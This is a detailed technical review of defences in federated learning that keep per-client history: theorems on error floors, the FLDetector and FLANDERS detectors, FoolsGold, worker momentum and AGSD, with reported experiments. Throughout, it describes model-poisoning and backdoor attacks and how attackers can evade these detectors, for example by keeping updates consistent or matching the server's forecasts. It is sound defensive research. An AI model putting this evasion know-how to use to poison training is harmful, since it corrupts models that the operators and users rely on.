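The proof also requires at least 4(1 + log t) malicious clients, which comes to 32 for t = 1,000 rounds. It does not cover smaller federations, but they are not necessarily safe.

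The proof constructs two situations that look the same in every round. In this numerical version, there are 100 clients, and σ and μ are both 1:

- **No attack.** Each client's gradient is usually x, but with a probability of 4% it is x − 5. The average gradient is x − 0.2, so the best model is x = 0.2.
- **Attack by 24 clients.** Every honest gradient is x, so the best model is x = 0. In each round, the attackers randomly choose how many of them will send x − 5, with the same probabilities as in the situation without an attack. The average is four, and the remaining attackers send x.

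In both situations, the server typically receives about four gradients of x − 5 and 96 of x. What it receives would differ only if more than 24 unusual gradients were due in one round, which is extremely unlikely. A permutation-invariant algorithm therefore produces the same model in both situations, even though the correct value is 0 when there is an attack and 0.2 when there isn't. Settling on either value is wrong in one situation, and a compromise of 0.1 is wrong in both.

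A record of each client's gradients would reveal the difference. Over 50 rounds, the server receives about 200 unusual gradients. Without an attack, they come from across the federation's 100 clients, about two per client, but with an attack they all come from the same 24 clients, about eight each.

### What 36 rounds reveal

Suppose honest updates vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker's updates vary just as much but are shifted by 0.5. The shift cannot be detected in a single round, since about 31% of honest updates lie at least that far from the true value in the same direction. However, a record of the attacker's updates across rounds quickly becomes informative.

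The average of 36 updates from the same client varies much less than a single update. If the noise is independent from round to round, the average's standard error is 1/√36, or about 0.17, so a shift of 0.5 is three standard errors. Only about 0.13% of honest clients would have an average that far out in that direction by chance.

Even so, a server that flags clients whose averages lie beyond three standard errors would catch only half of these attackers after 36 updates, because the attackers' averages are centred on that threshold. The table shows how the share caught grows with the number of updates recorded.

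| Updates per client | Standard error | Shift in standard errors | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 8 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 6% |
| 36 | 0.17 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 64 | 0.13 | 4.0 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 98% |

If the server samples ten of 100 clients per round, collecting 36 updates from one client takes about 360 rounds on average. Phones training the English Gboard model could contribute at most eight updates each in 5,000 rounds, so a record of each client's updates would catch very few attackers of this kind. The true value also changes as the model improves, so in practice the server would compare each update with the others in its round and then average the differences for each client.

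### Global history does not help

Averaging over time works only if the server averages each client separately. Suppose 20 of the 100 clients shift their updates by 0.5, which moves the overall average by 0.1. After 36 rounds in which every client takes part, the server can measure the overall average to within about 0.02. However, it has no attack-free average to compare this with, so it cannot detect the shift.

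The definition of permutation invariance lets an algorithm use every past round, as long as it ignores which client sent what. Theorem II therefore also covers algorithms that keep past global models or pooled statistics. The proof by Karimireddy and colleagues supports the conclusion that a server relying only on clients' updates needs history linked to individual clients. This is narrower than their description of the result as showing that history is necessary.

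Their own robust rule, centered clipping, uses only global history. In each round, the server starts from the previous round's combined update and limits how far each new update can depart from it. Without any record of individual clients, the rule also lost accuracy under the attack described above. FedNIA's autoencoder and the stored global models of Dou and colleagues contain no client labels either, so both methods would face the same error floor in the theorem's setting.

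### Clean data on the server does

The theorem covers algorithms whose output depends only on what clients send. A server with its own clean data has more evidence, because it can compute gradients from that data. In the example with 100 clients, if there were no attack, the chance that 100 of these gradients would include no x − 5 would be only 1.7%, so the server could soon be fairly sure whether it was under attack.

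Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, prove this for a method called AutoBANT. In each round, the server searches for the set of client weights that most reduces the loss on its own small dataset. It updates the model with those weights and keeps none of them for the next round. With T rounds, step size γ and h honest clients, the average squared gradient is at most:

$$\frac{4\Delta}{\gamma T} + \frac{6L\gamma\sigma^2}{h} + 3\delta_1 + 2\zeta(N) + \frac{4\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

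Δ is the initial error on the server's data, and L limits how abruptly the gradient can change. The noise σ² appears only in the second term, which shrinks as the server takes smaller steps, so noise no longer leaves a fixed error. The remaining terms come from relying on the server's data and reflect differences between clients' data (δ₁), the limited size N of the server's sample (ζ), and errors in the search for the best weights (ε). Because the last term is divided by γ, the search must become more precise as the steps get smaller.

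AutoBANT needs only one honest client rather than an honest majority. Molodtsov and colleagues tested it on heart recordings from five hospitals, with 100 recordings from a public dataset on the server. Without an attack, its F1 score for detecting one heart condition was 0.781. The score fell to 0.690 when 80% of the clients sent manipulated gradients, and to 0.276 when 60% flipped their labels. (The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

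BANT, a related method that does carry a weight for each client between rounds, scored 0.777 against the flipped labels. The two methods also calculate their weights differently, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of memory. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute AutoBANT's weaker results against some other attacks to its search procedure, which leaves attackers with small weights instead of none.

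### Limits of the theorem

Theorem II is a worst-case result. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) treats it as a limitation of memoryless methods and does not claim that they fail on every problem. An operator can also lower the floor without keeping any records by using larger batches. The variance σ² is inversely proportional to batch size, so batches four times as large reduce the floor to a quarter but require more computing on each client.

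The assumption that clients have identically distributed data matters most when it comes to the remedy. The floor still exists with non-IID data, but keeping a record removes only part of the error. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, separate the two parts for a broad class of robust rules. Without memory, the squared gradient has a floor of order:

$$\frac{\kappa\,(\sigma^2 + G^2)}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

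Here κ measures how imprecise the robust rule is, and G and B measure how much the clients' data differ. If each client sends a running average of its gradients (worker momentum), the σ² term disappears but the G² term remains. Ruan and colleagues prove that no step size or momentum setting covered by their analysis can remove it.

Their experiments on handwritten digits, with 17 honest clients and no attackers, show the same split. When clients had similar data and used one image per batch, robust rules did much worse than plain averaging unless the clients sent running averages. Running averages made almost no difference when clients had very different data and used 64 images per batch.

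A detector that keeps records has a similar problem. If an honest client's unusual data always shifts its updates by half a standard deviation, its average will also be three standard errors out after 36 updates, and the client will look more suspicious as the record grows.

Some of the variation between clients persists even when their data comes from the same distribution. If a client has a fixed set of n examples and uses all of them in every round, any quirk in that set affects every update in the same way, and averaging over rounds cannot remove it. Yin and colleagues show that for some problems no algorithm, with or without memory, can reduce the error in the model's parameters below the order of:

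$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\left(\delta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

In federated averaging, clients usually make several passes over their own data in each round. Much of the variation between their updates therefore probably persists from round to round, and a record of each client's updates would help less than the 36-round example suggests.

The theorem also assumes that the same clients are malicious throughout. If different clients can be malicious in each round, the floor applies to every algorithm, including those that keep records.

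Finally, the theorem is about the model's overall loss, which a backdoor may barely affect, and Karimireddy and colleagues call backdoors "orthogonal" to the attacks they study. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a server needs client records to stop backdoors, and SURA's success against them without such records is consistent with it.

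## Predicting each client's next update from its record

A server can use its record of each client to predict the client's next update. If the actual update is very different, the client may have manipulated it. FLDetector predicts each client's update from its last one, while FLANDERS forecasts all the clients' models together. Both caught most attackers in most of their designers' tests, and FLANDERS did so even when 80% of clients were malicious. But both check only whether a client is predictable, so they can miss a malicious client whose updates are predictable.

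### FLDetector's prediction

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, start from a simple case in which each client's update is the gradient of its loss on all its data. An honest client's gradient then changes between rounds only because the global model has changed. The mean value theorem from calculus gives the size of the change:

$$g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + H_i^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here g_i^t is client i's update in round t and w_t is the global model. H_i^t is the client's Hessian, averaged over the path from the old model to the new one. The Hessian is a matrix that describes how the gradient responds to small changes in each parameter.

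The server can't compute this matrix, because it depends on the client's data. It would also be enormous, with about 2.8 trillion entries for a network of 1,663,370 parameters. FLDetector therefore uses a single approximate Hessian, Ĥ, for every client, and predicts:

$$\hat g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + \hat H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

The approximation comes from L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm. It fits a Hessian to recent changes in the global model and the corresponding changes in the combined update. It computes only the product that the prediction needs, without writing out the whole matrix.

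With one parameter, the Hessian is a slope. Suppose the global model moved from 0.80 to 1.00, and the combined gradient rose from −1.00 to −0.50. The slope is 0.50/0.20 = 2.5. If the model then moves from 1.00 to 1.10, the server predicts that every client's gradient will rise by 2.5 × 0.10 = 0.25. The table shows four of the clients.

| Client | Last update | Predicted | Sent | Distance | Share of total |
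|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, typical data | −0.40 | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.02 | 3% |
| Honest, unusual data | −3.00 | −2.75 | −2.69 | 0.06 | 10% |
| Malicious, reverses its gradient | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 82% |
| Malicious, trains normally on mislabelled data | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.03 | 5% |

The honest client with unusual data sends by far the most extreme update, so a test that compared clients with one another would probably reject it. FLDetector instead compares the update with a prediction based on the client's own past updates, and the distance between the two is small. This is the method's main advantage for non-IID data.

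The method doesn't entirely remove the problem, because clients with unusual data may also have unusual Hessians. If this client's true slope were 6 instead of 2.5, its gradient would rise by 0.60 and its distance from the prediction would be 0.35. Random batches and repeated local training steps also make updates differ from the prediction, because the equation describes a single step on all the client's data.

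The last row shows a more serious weakness. The equation holds for any fixed dataset, including a poisoned one, so a client that trains normally on mislabelled data is as predictable as an honest client.

### Suspicion scores and clustering

The size of the distances varies from round to round, so the server divides each client's distance by the total for all clients, as in the table's last column. It then averages these shares over a window of N rounds to get the client's suspicion score:

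$$s_i^t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=0}^{N-1}\frac{d_i^{\,t-r}}{\sum_j d_j^{\,t-r}}$$

Here d_i^t is client i's distance in round t. The shares in each round add up to 1, so with 100 clients the average score is always 0.01. If 72 honest clients average 0.005, the other 28 must average about 0.023. An attack therefore raises the attackers' scores and lowers the honest clients' scores.

FLDetector's prediction uses only the last full update from each client, although Khan and colleagues, who later re-tested the method, describe it as needing updates from the past few rounds. The window applies to the distances and to the global history that L-BFGS uses.

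To decide whether anyone is malicious, the server takes these steps in each round:

1. It rescales the scores so that they run from 0 to 1.
2. It sorts them into one cluster, then two, and so on up to ten, using k-means, an algorithm that groups each number with the nearest cluster average.
3. It compares how tight the clusters are with the result for 20 sets of random, evenly spread numbers. This comparison, called the gap statistic, gives the number of clusters that the data supports.
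4. If the answer is one cluster, it flags nobody.
5. If the answer is more than one, it divides the clients into exactly two clusters and flags everyone in the cluster with the higher average score.

The server then removes the flagged clients and restarts training without them.

With the clustering step, the operator doesn't have to choose a threshold or guess the number of attackers. However, the step flags a whole cluster without checking why its members differ. If a federation contained 80 general hospitals and 20 children's hospitals, the two groups might form separate clusters with no attacker present. If a federation had typical clients, unusual honest clients and attackers, they might fall into three clusters, but the server would still divide them into two, and the unusual honest clients could end up in either one.

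Zhang and colleagues do not measure how often this happens, because every test they report included malicious clients. The rate matters because the server repeats the clustering in every round, and one false alarm is enough to expel clients and restart training.

### What the theorem assumes

Zhang and colleagues also give a theorem, which concludes that a malicious client's expected suspicion score is higher than an honest client's. It requires all of the following:

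- The clients' data is IID.
- The server combines updates by plain averaging.
- No client's gradient changes too abruptly as the model changes. The constant L limits the rate of change.
- The learning rate is below 1/((N + 2)L), which is 1/(12L) for a window of ten rounds.
- Every malicious client sends the exact reverse of its true gradient in every round.

These conditions leave out most practical cases, since they exclude non-IID data and assume an attack so crude that few attackers would choose it. The theorem also compares only expected scores, so it doesn't bound how many clients the server will misclassify.

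The proof also covers only the first round of an attack in which a client reverses its gradient every round. It uses the distance between the reversed update and a prediction based on the client's true gradient in the previous round. After the first round, however, the client's record contains a reversed gradient, and the server would base its prediction on that. In the table, the proof would use a distance of 0.30 for this client, while the server would measure 0.50. The conclusion may still be correct, and it holds in this example.

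### How FLDetector performed

The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. Zhang and colleagues trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 with 100 clients per dataset. They also trained on FEMNIST with 300 clients, each holding one writer's characters. The data was non-IID. All clients took part in every round, and 28% were malicious. The window was ten rounds, and detection began in round 50 because scores were unstable at first.

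The tests included one untargeted attack, meant to damage the model in general, and three backdoors. In the scaling attack, malicious clients train on images with a trigger and multiply their updates by 100. The distributed backdoor splits the trigger among four groups of attackers. The third backdoor, A Little Is Enough, keeps the malicious updates within a limited range so that robust aggregation rules don't remove them.

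The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 when the server combined updates with the median. A model trained only by the honest clients reached 65.8% accuracy.

| Attack | Measure | Without FLDetector | With FLDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Accuracy | 27.8% | 65.9% |
| Scaling | Backdoor success | 91.2% | 2.4% |
| Distributed backdoor | Backdoor success | 93.5% | 1.9% |
| A Little Is Enough | Backdoor success | 95.2% | 1.8% |

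In the first three rows, FLDetector classified every client correctly. Against the A Little Is Enough attack, it missed two of the 28 attackers and removed about 11 of the 72 honest clients. The median could tolerate the two remaining attackers, but the removed honest clients no longer contributed to training.

On FEMNIST, FLDetector caught every attacker in all 16 combinations of attack and aggregation rule. Its false positive rate was usually zero, but it reached 20% for the scaling attack under plain averaging, where the server expelled about 43 of 216 honest clients. Zhang and colleagues suggest that FLDetector does better with robust aggregation rules because attackers then distort the combined update less, which makes the approximate Hessian more accurate.

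Pairing FLDetector with a robust rule can also help against attackers that it misses. On MNIST with plain averaging, FLDetector missed three of the 28 clients carrying out the scaling attack. The backdoor's success rate fell only from 99.8% to 99.6%, because a single attacker can plant a backdoor under plain averaging.

One of two simplified versions of FLDetector ignores the prediction and scores clients by the size of their updates, which shows how much the prediction contributes. Against the scaling attack on MNIST with plain averaging, this version classified 97% of clients correctly, compared with 81% for the full method. The attack multiplies updates by 100, so they stand out without any history. But against A Little Is Enough on MNIST, the simplified version classified at most 12% of clients correctly under any aggregation rule, while the full method made no mistakes.

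The other version keeps the record but leaves out the Hessian, so it predicts that each client will repeat its last update. Against the untargeted attack on FEMNIST with the median, it missed 54% of attackers and flagged 28% of honest clients, while the full method made no errors. On CIFAR-10, the two were about equally accurate against the scaling attack and the distributed backdoor. The Hessian therefore seems to matter most when the attack is subtle or the clients' updates change a lot between rounds.

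Window sizes from 3 to 20 rounds gave similar results, although very short windows were slightly less accurate because the scores fluctuated more. The number of attackers mattered more. On CIFAR-10 with the median, accuracy began to fall at about 20 attackers for A Little Is Enough and 30 for the untargeted attack. Accuracy also fell once the clients' data differed enough from one another, and the threshold varied by attack.

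In a separate test, attackers poisoned their updates for 50 rounds, behaved honestly for 50, and repeated the cycle. Their scores rose quickly during each attack and returned to about the honest level afterwards. FLDetector could catch them around round 60, ten rounds into the first attack. A server that missed them then would have no trace of the attack after ten honest rounds, because its window would cover only those rounds.

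### FLANDERS: forecasting all clients together

FLDetector predicts a client's next update from its last update, using the same Hessian for every client. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, instead arrange all the clients' models in a table and forecast the whole table. Their detector, FLANDERS, is meant to work even when most clients are malicious.

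They first checked whether honest clients are easier to predict than malicious ones. On MNIST, they compared one honest and one malicious client over 50 rounds, using mutual information, a measure of how much one model reveals about the next. The honest client's models were more predictable under all four attacks tested, and the differences were statistically significant. But with only two clients, the test provides little evidence about how much honest clients differ from one another.

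FLANDERS represents each round as a matrix Θ_t, with one column for each client and one row for each model parameter. It forecasts the next matrix with a method from econometrics called matrix autoregression:

$$\hat\Theta_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B$$

The matrix A describes how parameters influence one another between rounds, and B does the same for clients. If both were identity matrices, the server would forecast that each client resends its previous model. The server fits A and B to recent rounds by minimising the squared forecast error. When either matrix is fixed, a formula gives the best value of the other, so the server alternates between the two for 100 repetitions.

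The matrix A has a row and a column for every parameter, which would make it far too large for most networks. FLANDERS therefore uses a fixed random sample of 500 parameters. With 100 clients, A and B together still contain 260,000 numbers, while two past rounds provide only 100,000 values to fit them to. Many different forecasting rules would fit the past rounds equally well, so a good fit isn't evidence of a good forecast. In one set of tests, however, detection remained perfect when the sample was cut to 100 parameters.

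The anomaly score is the distance between the model a client sends and its forecast. A client that was absent from the previous round has no forecast, so the server measures the distance from the current global model instead:

$$s_c^t = \begin{cases} \lVert \theta_c^t - \hat\theta_c^t \rVert & \text{if client } c \text{ took part in round } t-1 \\ \lVert \theta_c^t - \theta^t \rVert & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

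Here θ_c^t is the model that client c sends and θ^t is the global model. The server keeps the k clients with the lowest scores and discards the others for that round. It can then combine the remaining models with any rule, such as a plain average or Krum.

Before the server uses the round for later forecasts, it replaces each flagged client's entry with either the client's model from the previous round, if that seems sound, or the current global model. Without this step, an attacker's next poisoned model would resemble the poisoned one on record, and its score would fall. If the attacker returned to honest training, its model would be far from the record and the server would keep rejecting it.

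### Ten clients over three rounds

Gabrielli and colleagues illustrate the procedure with ten clients, four of which take part in each round. Client 3 is malicious from the start.

| Round | Clients | Compared with a forecast | Compared with the global model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 7, 9 | None | None |
| 2 | 1, 3, 6, 9 | 3, 9 | 1, 6 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2, 4, 5 |

In round 1 the server has no history, so it can't compute scores. It should use a robust rule such as Krum, because a plain average would let client 3 corrupt the global model and make the client's next poisoned model look normal.

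In round 2, the server has forecasts for clients 3 and 9, and it compares clients 1 and 6 with the global model. Client 3 gets a high score. The server is set to keep two clients, so it averages the models of clients 1 and 9 and discards those of clients 3 and 6. It then replaces client 3's entry with the global model, because the entry from round 1 was also poisoned. A real server wouldn't know when the client turned malicious, so the global model is probably the safer replacement.

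In round 3, only client 3 has a forecast, which starts from the replacement entry. Clients 4 and 5 are new. Client 2 took part in round 1, but the server treats it as new because it missed round 2. If the server sampled four of ten clients at random each round, an average of 60% of those sampled would have no forecast in each round after the first.

Two steps in the example are unexplained. The server makes forecasts in round 2, when it has only one earlier round, but fitting A and B requires at least two consecutive rounds. The server also keeps client 6's entry, although the general procedure would replace it because the server discarded that client's model.

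Client 6 also shows a problem with the cold-start rule. Nothing in the example suggests that this client is malicious, but its model is discarded because the server can keep only two models. The server ranks new and returning clients together, even though their scores measure different things. If the forecasts are accurate, honest returning clients will have low scores, while honest newcomers will have higher ones because local training moves their models away from the global model. The server would then tend to discard newcomers first, especially those with unusual data.

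When few clients return from one round to the next, this rule applies to nearly every client in the round. Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge that FLANDERS then becomes a heuristic similar to Krum, and they consider FLANDERS better suited to cross-silo training.

### Tests with a malicious majority

The main tests ran for 50 rounds with 100 clients holding non-IID data. Every client took part in every round, so no new clients appeared after the first. The attacks were all untargeted and included A Little Is Enough, random noise and two that search for the most damaging update. The attackers could see the honest clients' models.

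When 80% of clients were malicious, FLANDERS identified every attacker and flagged no honest client, for all four attacks and all four image datasets. The table shows the range of accuracy across the attacks when the server averaged the remaining models.

| Dataset | Plain averaging | With FLDetector | With FLANDERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11–21% | 12–23% | 75–84% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10–24% | 3–19% | 66–70% |
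| CIFAR-10 | 10–11% | 10% | 32–33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 1% | 9–11% |

These figures are for the best of the 50 rounds, which an operator could identify only with trustworthy test data. On MNIST, accuracy rose to 87–90% when the server combined FLANDERS with MultiKrum. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was low partly because training was short and only 20 honest clients remained in each round.

The median and Krum fail when most clients are malicious because they compare clients with one another. FLANDERS can cope with a malicious majority because it compares clients with forecasts, but only if the record behind the forecasts is sound. The start of training is therefore critical, since the server has no history in the first round and the robust rules suggested for that round can also fail if most clients are malicious. Gabrielli and colleagues write that attacks began in the first round,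 but the caption of their MNIST accuracy plot for 80% malicious clients gives the third.

FLANDERS had more trouble when only 20% of clients were malicious. It still identified every attacker in three of the four attacks. Against the fourth, OPT, only 13% of the clients it flagged on MNIST were malicious, fewer than the 20% expected from choosing at random. The server therefore discarded about 17 honest clients per round and kept about 17 attackers. Accuracy was 62%, compared with 63% without FLANDERS. On CIFAR-10, 58% of the flagged clients were malicious, and on CIFAR-100 all of them were.

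When the OPT attack controls 80% of clients, its updates are much more extreme and easier to detect, but they stay close to the honest models when it controls fewer. In a test on MNIST with 30% malicious clients, the average anomaly score was 0.64 for OPT's clients and 0.54 for honest ones, compared with 211 and 1.2 for the random-noise attack.

The tests also relied on the number of malicious clients, which an operator wouldn't normally know. Gabrielli and colleagues say that FLANDERS doesn't require this number, but the server must choose k, the number of clients to keep. Flower's *FLANDERS*, a guide to reproducing the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST experiments with the public code, sets k to the total number of clients minus the number of malicious ones. An operator who prepared for 20 attackers when there were none would discard 20 honest clients in every round. Gabrielli and colleagues mention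 a score threshold as an alternative, which wouldn't require a fixed number of clients to keep.

### Different assumptions about attackers

In the FLANDERS tests, FLDetector did no better than chance. When 20% of clients were malicious, 18–22% of the clients it flagged were attackers, and when 80% were malicious, the figure was 79–80%. Zhang and colleagues tested different kinds of attackers, which may be why their results seem to contradict these.

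Zhang and colleagues kept the same clients malicious throughout. Gabrielli and colleagues chose a new random set of malicious clients in every round, reasoning that an attacker can compromise an honest client at any time. With 20% of clients malicious in each round, each client poisons its update in about two of every ten rounds. All clients therefore have similar suspicion scores over a ten-round window, and the scores no longer show which clients are malicious in the current round. FLANDERS is less affected because it scores each round separately and replaces the entries it flags.

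The comparison also seems to have left out FLDetector's clustering step. Precision always equalled recall, which happens when a detector flags exactly as many clients as there are attackers. Clustering wouldn't do that every time.

| | FLDetector | FLANDERS |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the prediction | The client's last update and a shared Hessian | All clients' models from the previous round |
| Evidence behind a decision | Average of ten rounds | Current round only |
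| Malicious clients | Same ones throughout | Can change every round |
| Number to flag | Clustering decides | Operator sets it |
| Client absent from the previous round | No rule | Compared with the global model |
| After a client is flagged | Permanent removal and restart | Exclusion for one round |
| Attacks tested | Untargeted and backdoor | Untargeted |
| Highest share of attackers tested | 40% | 80% |

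Neither assumption about attackers is very realistic. A compromised hospital server may stay compromised for weeks, which is closer to the FLDetector tests, but an attacker could still poison only some rounds. In the FLANDERS tests with 20% malicious clients, nearly every client would be malicious at some point during the 50 rounds. An attacker able to compromise all 100 clients would have little reason to use only a random 20 at a time.

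Both detectors also need clients to participate often, but for different reasons. FLDetector has no procedure for a client that missed the previous round, although its equation works for any two global models. A server could predict the change since the client's last appearance, but its Hessian estimate would probably be less accurate over a longer gap. FLANDERS can score a client that missed the previous round, but without using its record. With ten of 100 clients sampled per round, both detectors would make little use of the history they keep.

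### Malicious clients that behave consistently

Both detectors look for unexpected changes in a client's behaviour rather than for harmful behaviour. In the 36-round example, the average of the attacker's updates gradually reveals its constant shift. FLDetector would never accumulate this evidence, because the shift is present in both the last update and the new one and cancels out when the server compares them. Averaging the distances over a longer window doesn't help, because they no longer contain the shift.

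FLANDERS has much the same problem. If it doesn't flag the attacker at first, the shifted model becomes part of the record, and later forecasts will tend to include the shift. Neither detector therefore exposes a small, steady bias, though exposing one is the main benefit that the theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues suggests a record could have.

The scaling attack shows that FLDetector measures inconsistency rather than harm. If the client with mislabelled data in the first table multiplied its updates by 100, its last update would be 100 and its new one 122. FLDetector would predict 100.25, so the distance would rise from 0.03 to 21.75. The detector would catch the client because of the multiplication, not the mislabelled data. Zhang and colleagues used a factor of 100 in their tests, but the backdoor that Jia and colleagues tested worked without any multiplication.

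Zhang and colleagues anticipated that attackers might try to match the predictions, so they tested a version of the scaling attack that balanced damage against distance from the predicted update. FLDetector became less accurate as the attackers gave more weight to matching the prediction, but the backdoor's success rate stayed low because the updates also became less harmful. This suggested that attackers could not both match the predictions and do much damage.

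In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2025) defeated eight defences, including FLDetector, with malicious updates designed to look consistent across rounds.

The journal version of FLANDERS, published the same year, doesn't test this attack, but it tests attackers who know the server uses FLANDERS. Gabrielli and colleagues trained models with 20 clients, five of them malicious, for 20 rounds. The attackers used the same forecasting method as the server to make their models look predictable. In one setting they had to guess which parameters the server was checking, and in the other they knew. The table shows the accuracy of the global model.

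| Attackers' knowledge | Aggregation | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the parameters | Plain averaging | 84% | 68% | 45% |
| Guess the parameters | FLANDERS and averaging | 82% | 67% | 43% |
| Guess the parameters | MultiKrum | 87% | 72% | 41% |
| Guess the parameters | FLANDERS and MultiKrum | 90% | 72% | 47% |
| Know the parameters | Plain averaging | 78% | 68% | 25% |
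| Know the parameters | FLANDERS and averaging | 65% | 61% | 10% |
| Know the parameters | MultiKrum | 86% | 68% | 23% |
| Know the parameters | FLANDERS and MultiKrum | 73% | 60% | 10% |

When the attackers had to guess the parameters, FLANDERS improved MultiKrum on two of the three datasets but slightly reduced the accuracy of plain averaging. When they knew the parameters, using FLANDERS was worse in every case than not using it, and on CIFAR-10 the model did no better than random guessing. The attackers' models matched the forecasts more closely than honest models did, so the server kept the attackers and discarded honest clients.

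FLANDERS depends on keeping a fixed sample of 500 parameters secret throughout training, though Gabrielli and colleagues consider it unrealistic that attackers would know exactly which parameters the server checks. The server could draw a new sample in each round, but it would then have to store the clients' full models from recent rounds, because any parameter could be in the next sample.

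## Keeping a short summary in place of full updates

A server can keep a record of its clients without storing every update by using each new update to revise a running summary, then discarding the update. The summary may be one vector per client, one number per client, or a few statistics that aren't linked to any client. Smaller summaries take less storage, but they reveal fewer kinds of attack and can be misleading when a client's behaviour changes.

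### Running totals: FoolsGold and MUD-HoG

FoolsGold, which Tertulino and colleagues defeated with random noise, gives little weight to clients whose past updates add up to nearly the same direction. When client i sends the update u_i, the server adds it to the client's total:

$$H_i^t = H_i^{t-1} + u_i^t$$

The method assumes that attackers with a common goal resemble one another more than honest clients do.

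Adding up updates brings out a common goal. Suppose two attackers' updates each combine the same push, of length 0.5, with independent noise of length 1. In a model with many parameters, independent noise vectors are almost at right angles to one another. After t rounds, the cosine similarity of the two totals (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is therefore about:

$$\frac{(0.5t)^2}{(0.5t)^2 + t} = \frac{t}{t+4}$$

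The similarity between the attackers' totals rises from 0.20 after one round to 0.90 after 36. But the updates of honest clients with similar data also share a direction, the true gradient, so their totals converge too. FoolsGold therefore works only if honest clients have different data. There must also be at least two attackers, because it detects them by their similarity to each other.

A total also loses the order of events. A client that pushes one way for ten rounds and the opposite way for the next ten ends up with the same total as a client that sent nothing.

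Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning*, tested FoolsGold with 100 clients, 45 of which planted backdoors. Ten clients took part in each round. On CIFAR-10, the four backdoors succeeded on 71–100% of triggered images under FoolsGold and 73–100% under plain averaging. Each attacker poisoned only a quarter of its images, which may have made much of its update look like an honest one.

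MUD-HoG keeps two vectors per client, a short history of recent gradients and a long history of all of them. The short history shows sudden changes more clearly. If a client behaves honestly for 100 rounds and then shifts its updates by 5 for four rounds, its average over those four rounds moves by 5, while its average over all 104 rounds moves by only 0.19. A weak, steady push is easier to find in the long history, where more of the noise cancels out. Keeping both vectors takes twice as much storage as FoolsGold needs.

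### Worker momentum

With worker momentum, each client stores its own vector. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, client i computes a gradient g_i in each round, mixes it into its running average and sends the average to the server:

$$m_i^t = (1-\beta)\,g_i^t + \beta\, m_i^{t-1}$$

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. If β is 0.9, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09 and the one before that 0.081. The result is roughly an average over the last 1/(1 − β) rounds, in this case ten.

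If the noise in honest gradients is independent from round to round, averaging multiplies its variance by (1 − β)/(1 + β). A steady shift doesn't shrink, because the weights add up to 1. The table applies this to the earlier example, where honest updates had a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker's shift was 0.5.

| β | Standard deviation of honest momentum | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
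| 0 (no momentum) | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 7.1 |

To stay hidden, an attacker has to make its shift smaller, and a smaller shift does less damage. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the error floor in Theorem II then disappears. With M clients, a malicious share δ and a suitable robust rule, the average squared gradient after T rounds is of the order:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{M} + \delta\right)}$$

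Four times as many rounds halve this bound. To obtain it, the operator must choose a β closer to 1 for longer training.

They tested momentum on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, each using batches of 32 images. In three of the attacks (A Little Is Enough, flipped bits and flipped labels), five clients were malicious. In the fourth, 11 clients sent small pushes against the true gradient. Momentum generally improved all five robust rules tested, especially against A Little Is Enough and the small pushes, both of which hide in the noise. Against these two attacks, centered clipping with momentum performed almost as well as training without attackers. But the clients all drew on the same data distribution, and the results of Ruan and colleagues suggest that momentum helps much less when clients' data differ widely.

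The server stores nothing extra and doesn't need to tell clients apart. Momentum makes the robust aggregation rule more accurate but doesn't identify malicious clients.

Clients do have to return, though, and keep their vectors in the meantime. In the published algorithm the momentum starts at zero, so with β at 0.9 a client's first message is only a tenth of its gradient. A phone that takes part once never sends more than that. A client that returns after a long gap sends mostly old gradients, computed for a model that the server has since replaced.

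### One trust score per client: AGSD

A single number per client takes up almost no space, but its value depends on the test that produces it. AGSD, the detector of Ali and colleagues, tests each client's model for backdoors and adds the result to a trust score. In each round, the server takes these steps:

1. It scales the updates to a common length, averages them and sorts the clients into two groups.
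2. It alters 50 images of its own slightly, so that the averaged model misclassifies them.
3. It runs every client's model on the altered images. Backdoored models tend to put many of them in the attacker's target class, and with high confidence.
4. It gives each client a trust index γ_i, which is high if the model's answers are varied and uncertain.
5. It chooses the group with the higher average index and updates every client's score φ_i.

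The rule for the score is:

$$\varphi_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \varphi_i + \dfrac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_{\max}} & \text{if client } i \text{ is in the chosen group} \\[2ex] \varphi_i - \left(1 - \dfrac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_{\max}}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here γ_max is the highest index in the round. An honest client in the wrong group loses little if its index is close to the maximum. The server averages only the updates from clients that are in the chosen group and have a positive score.

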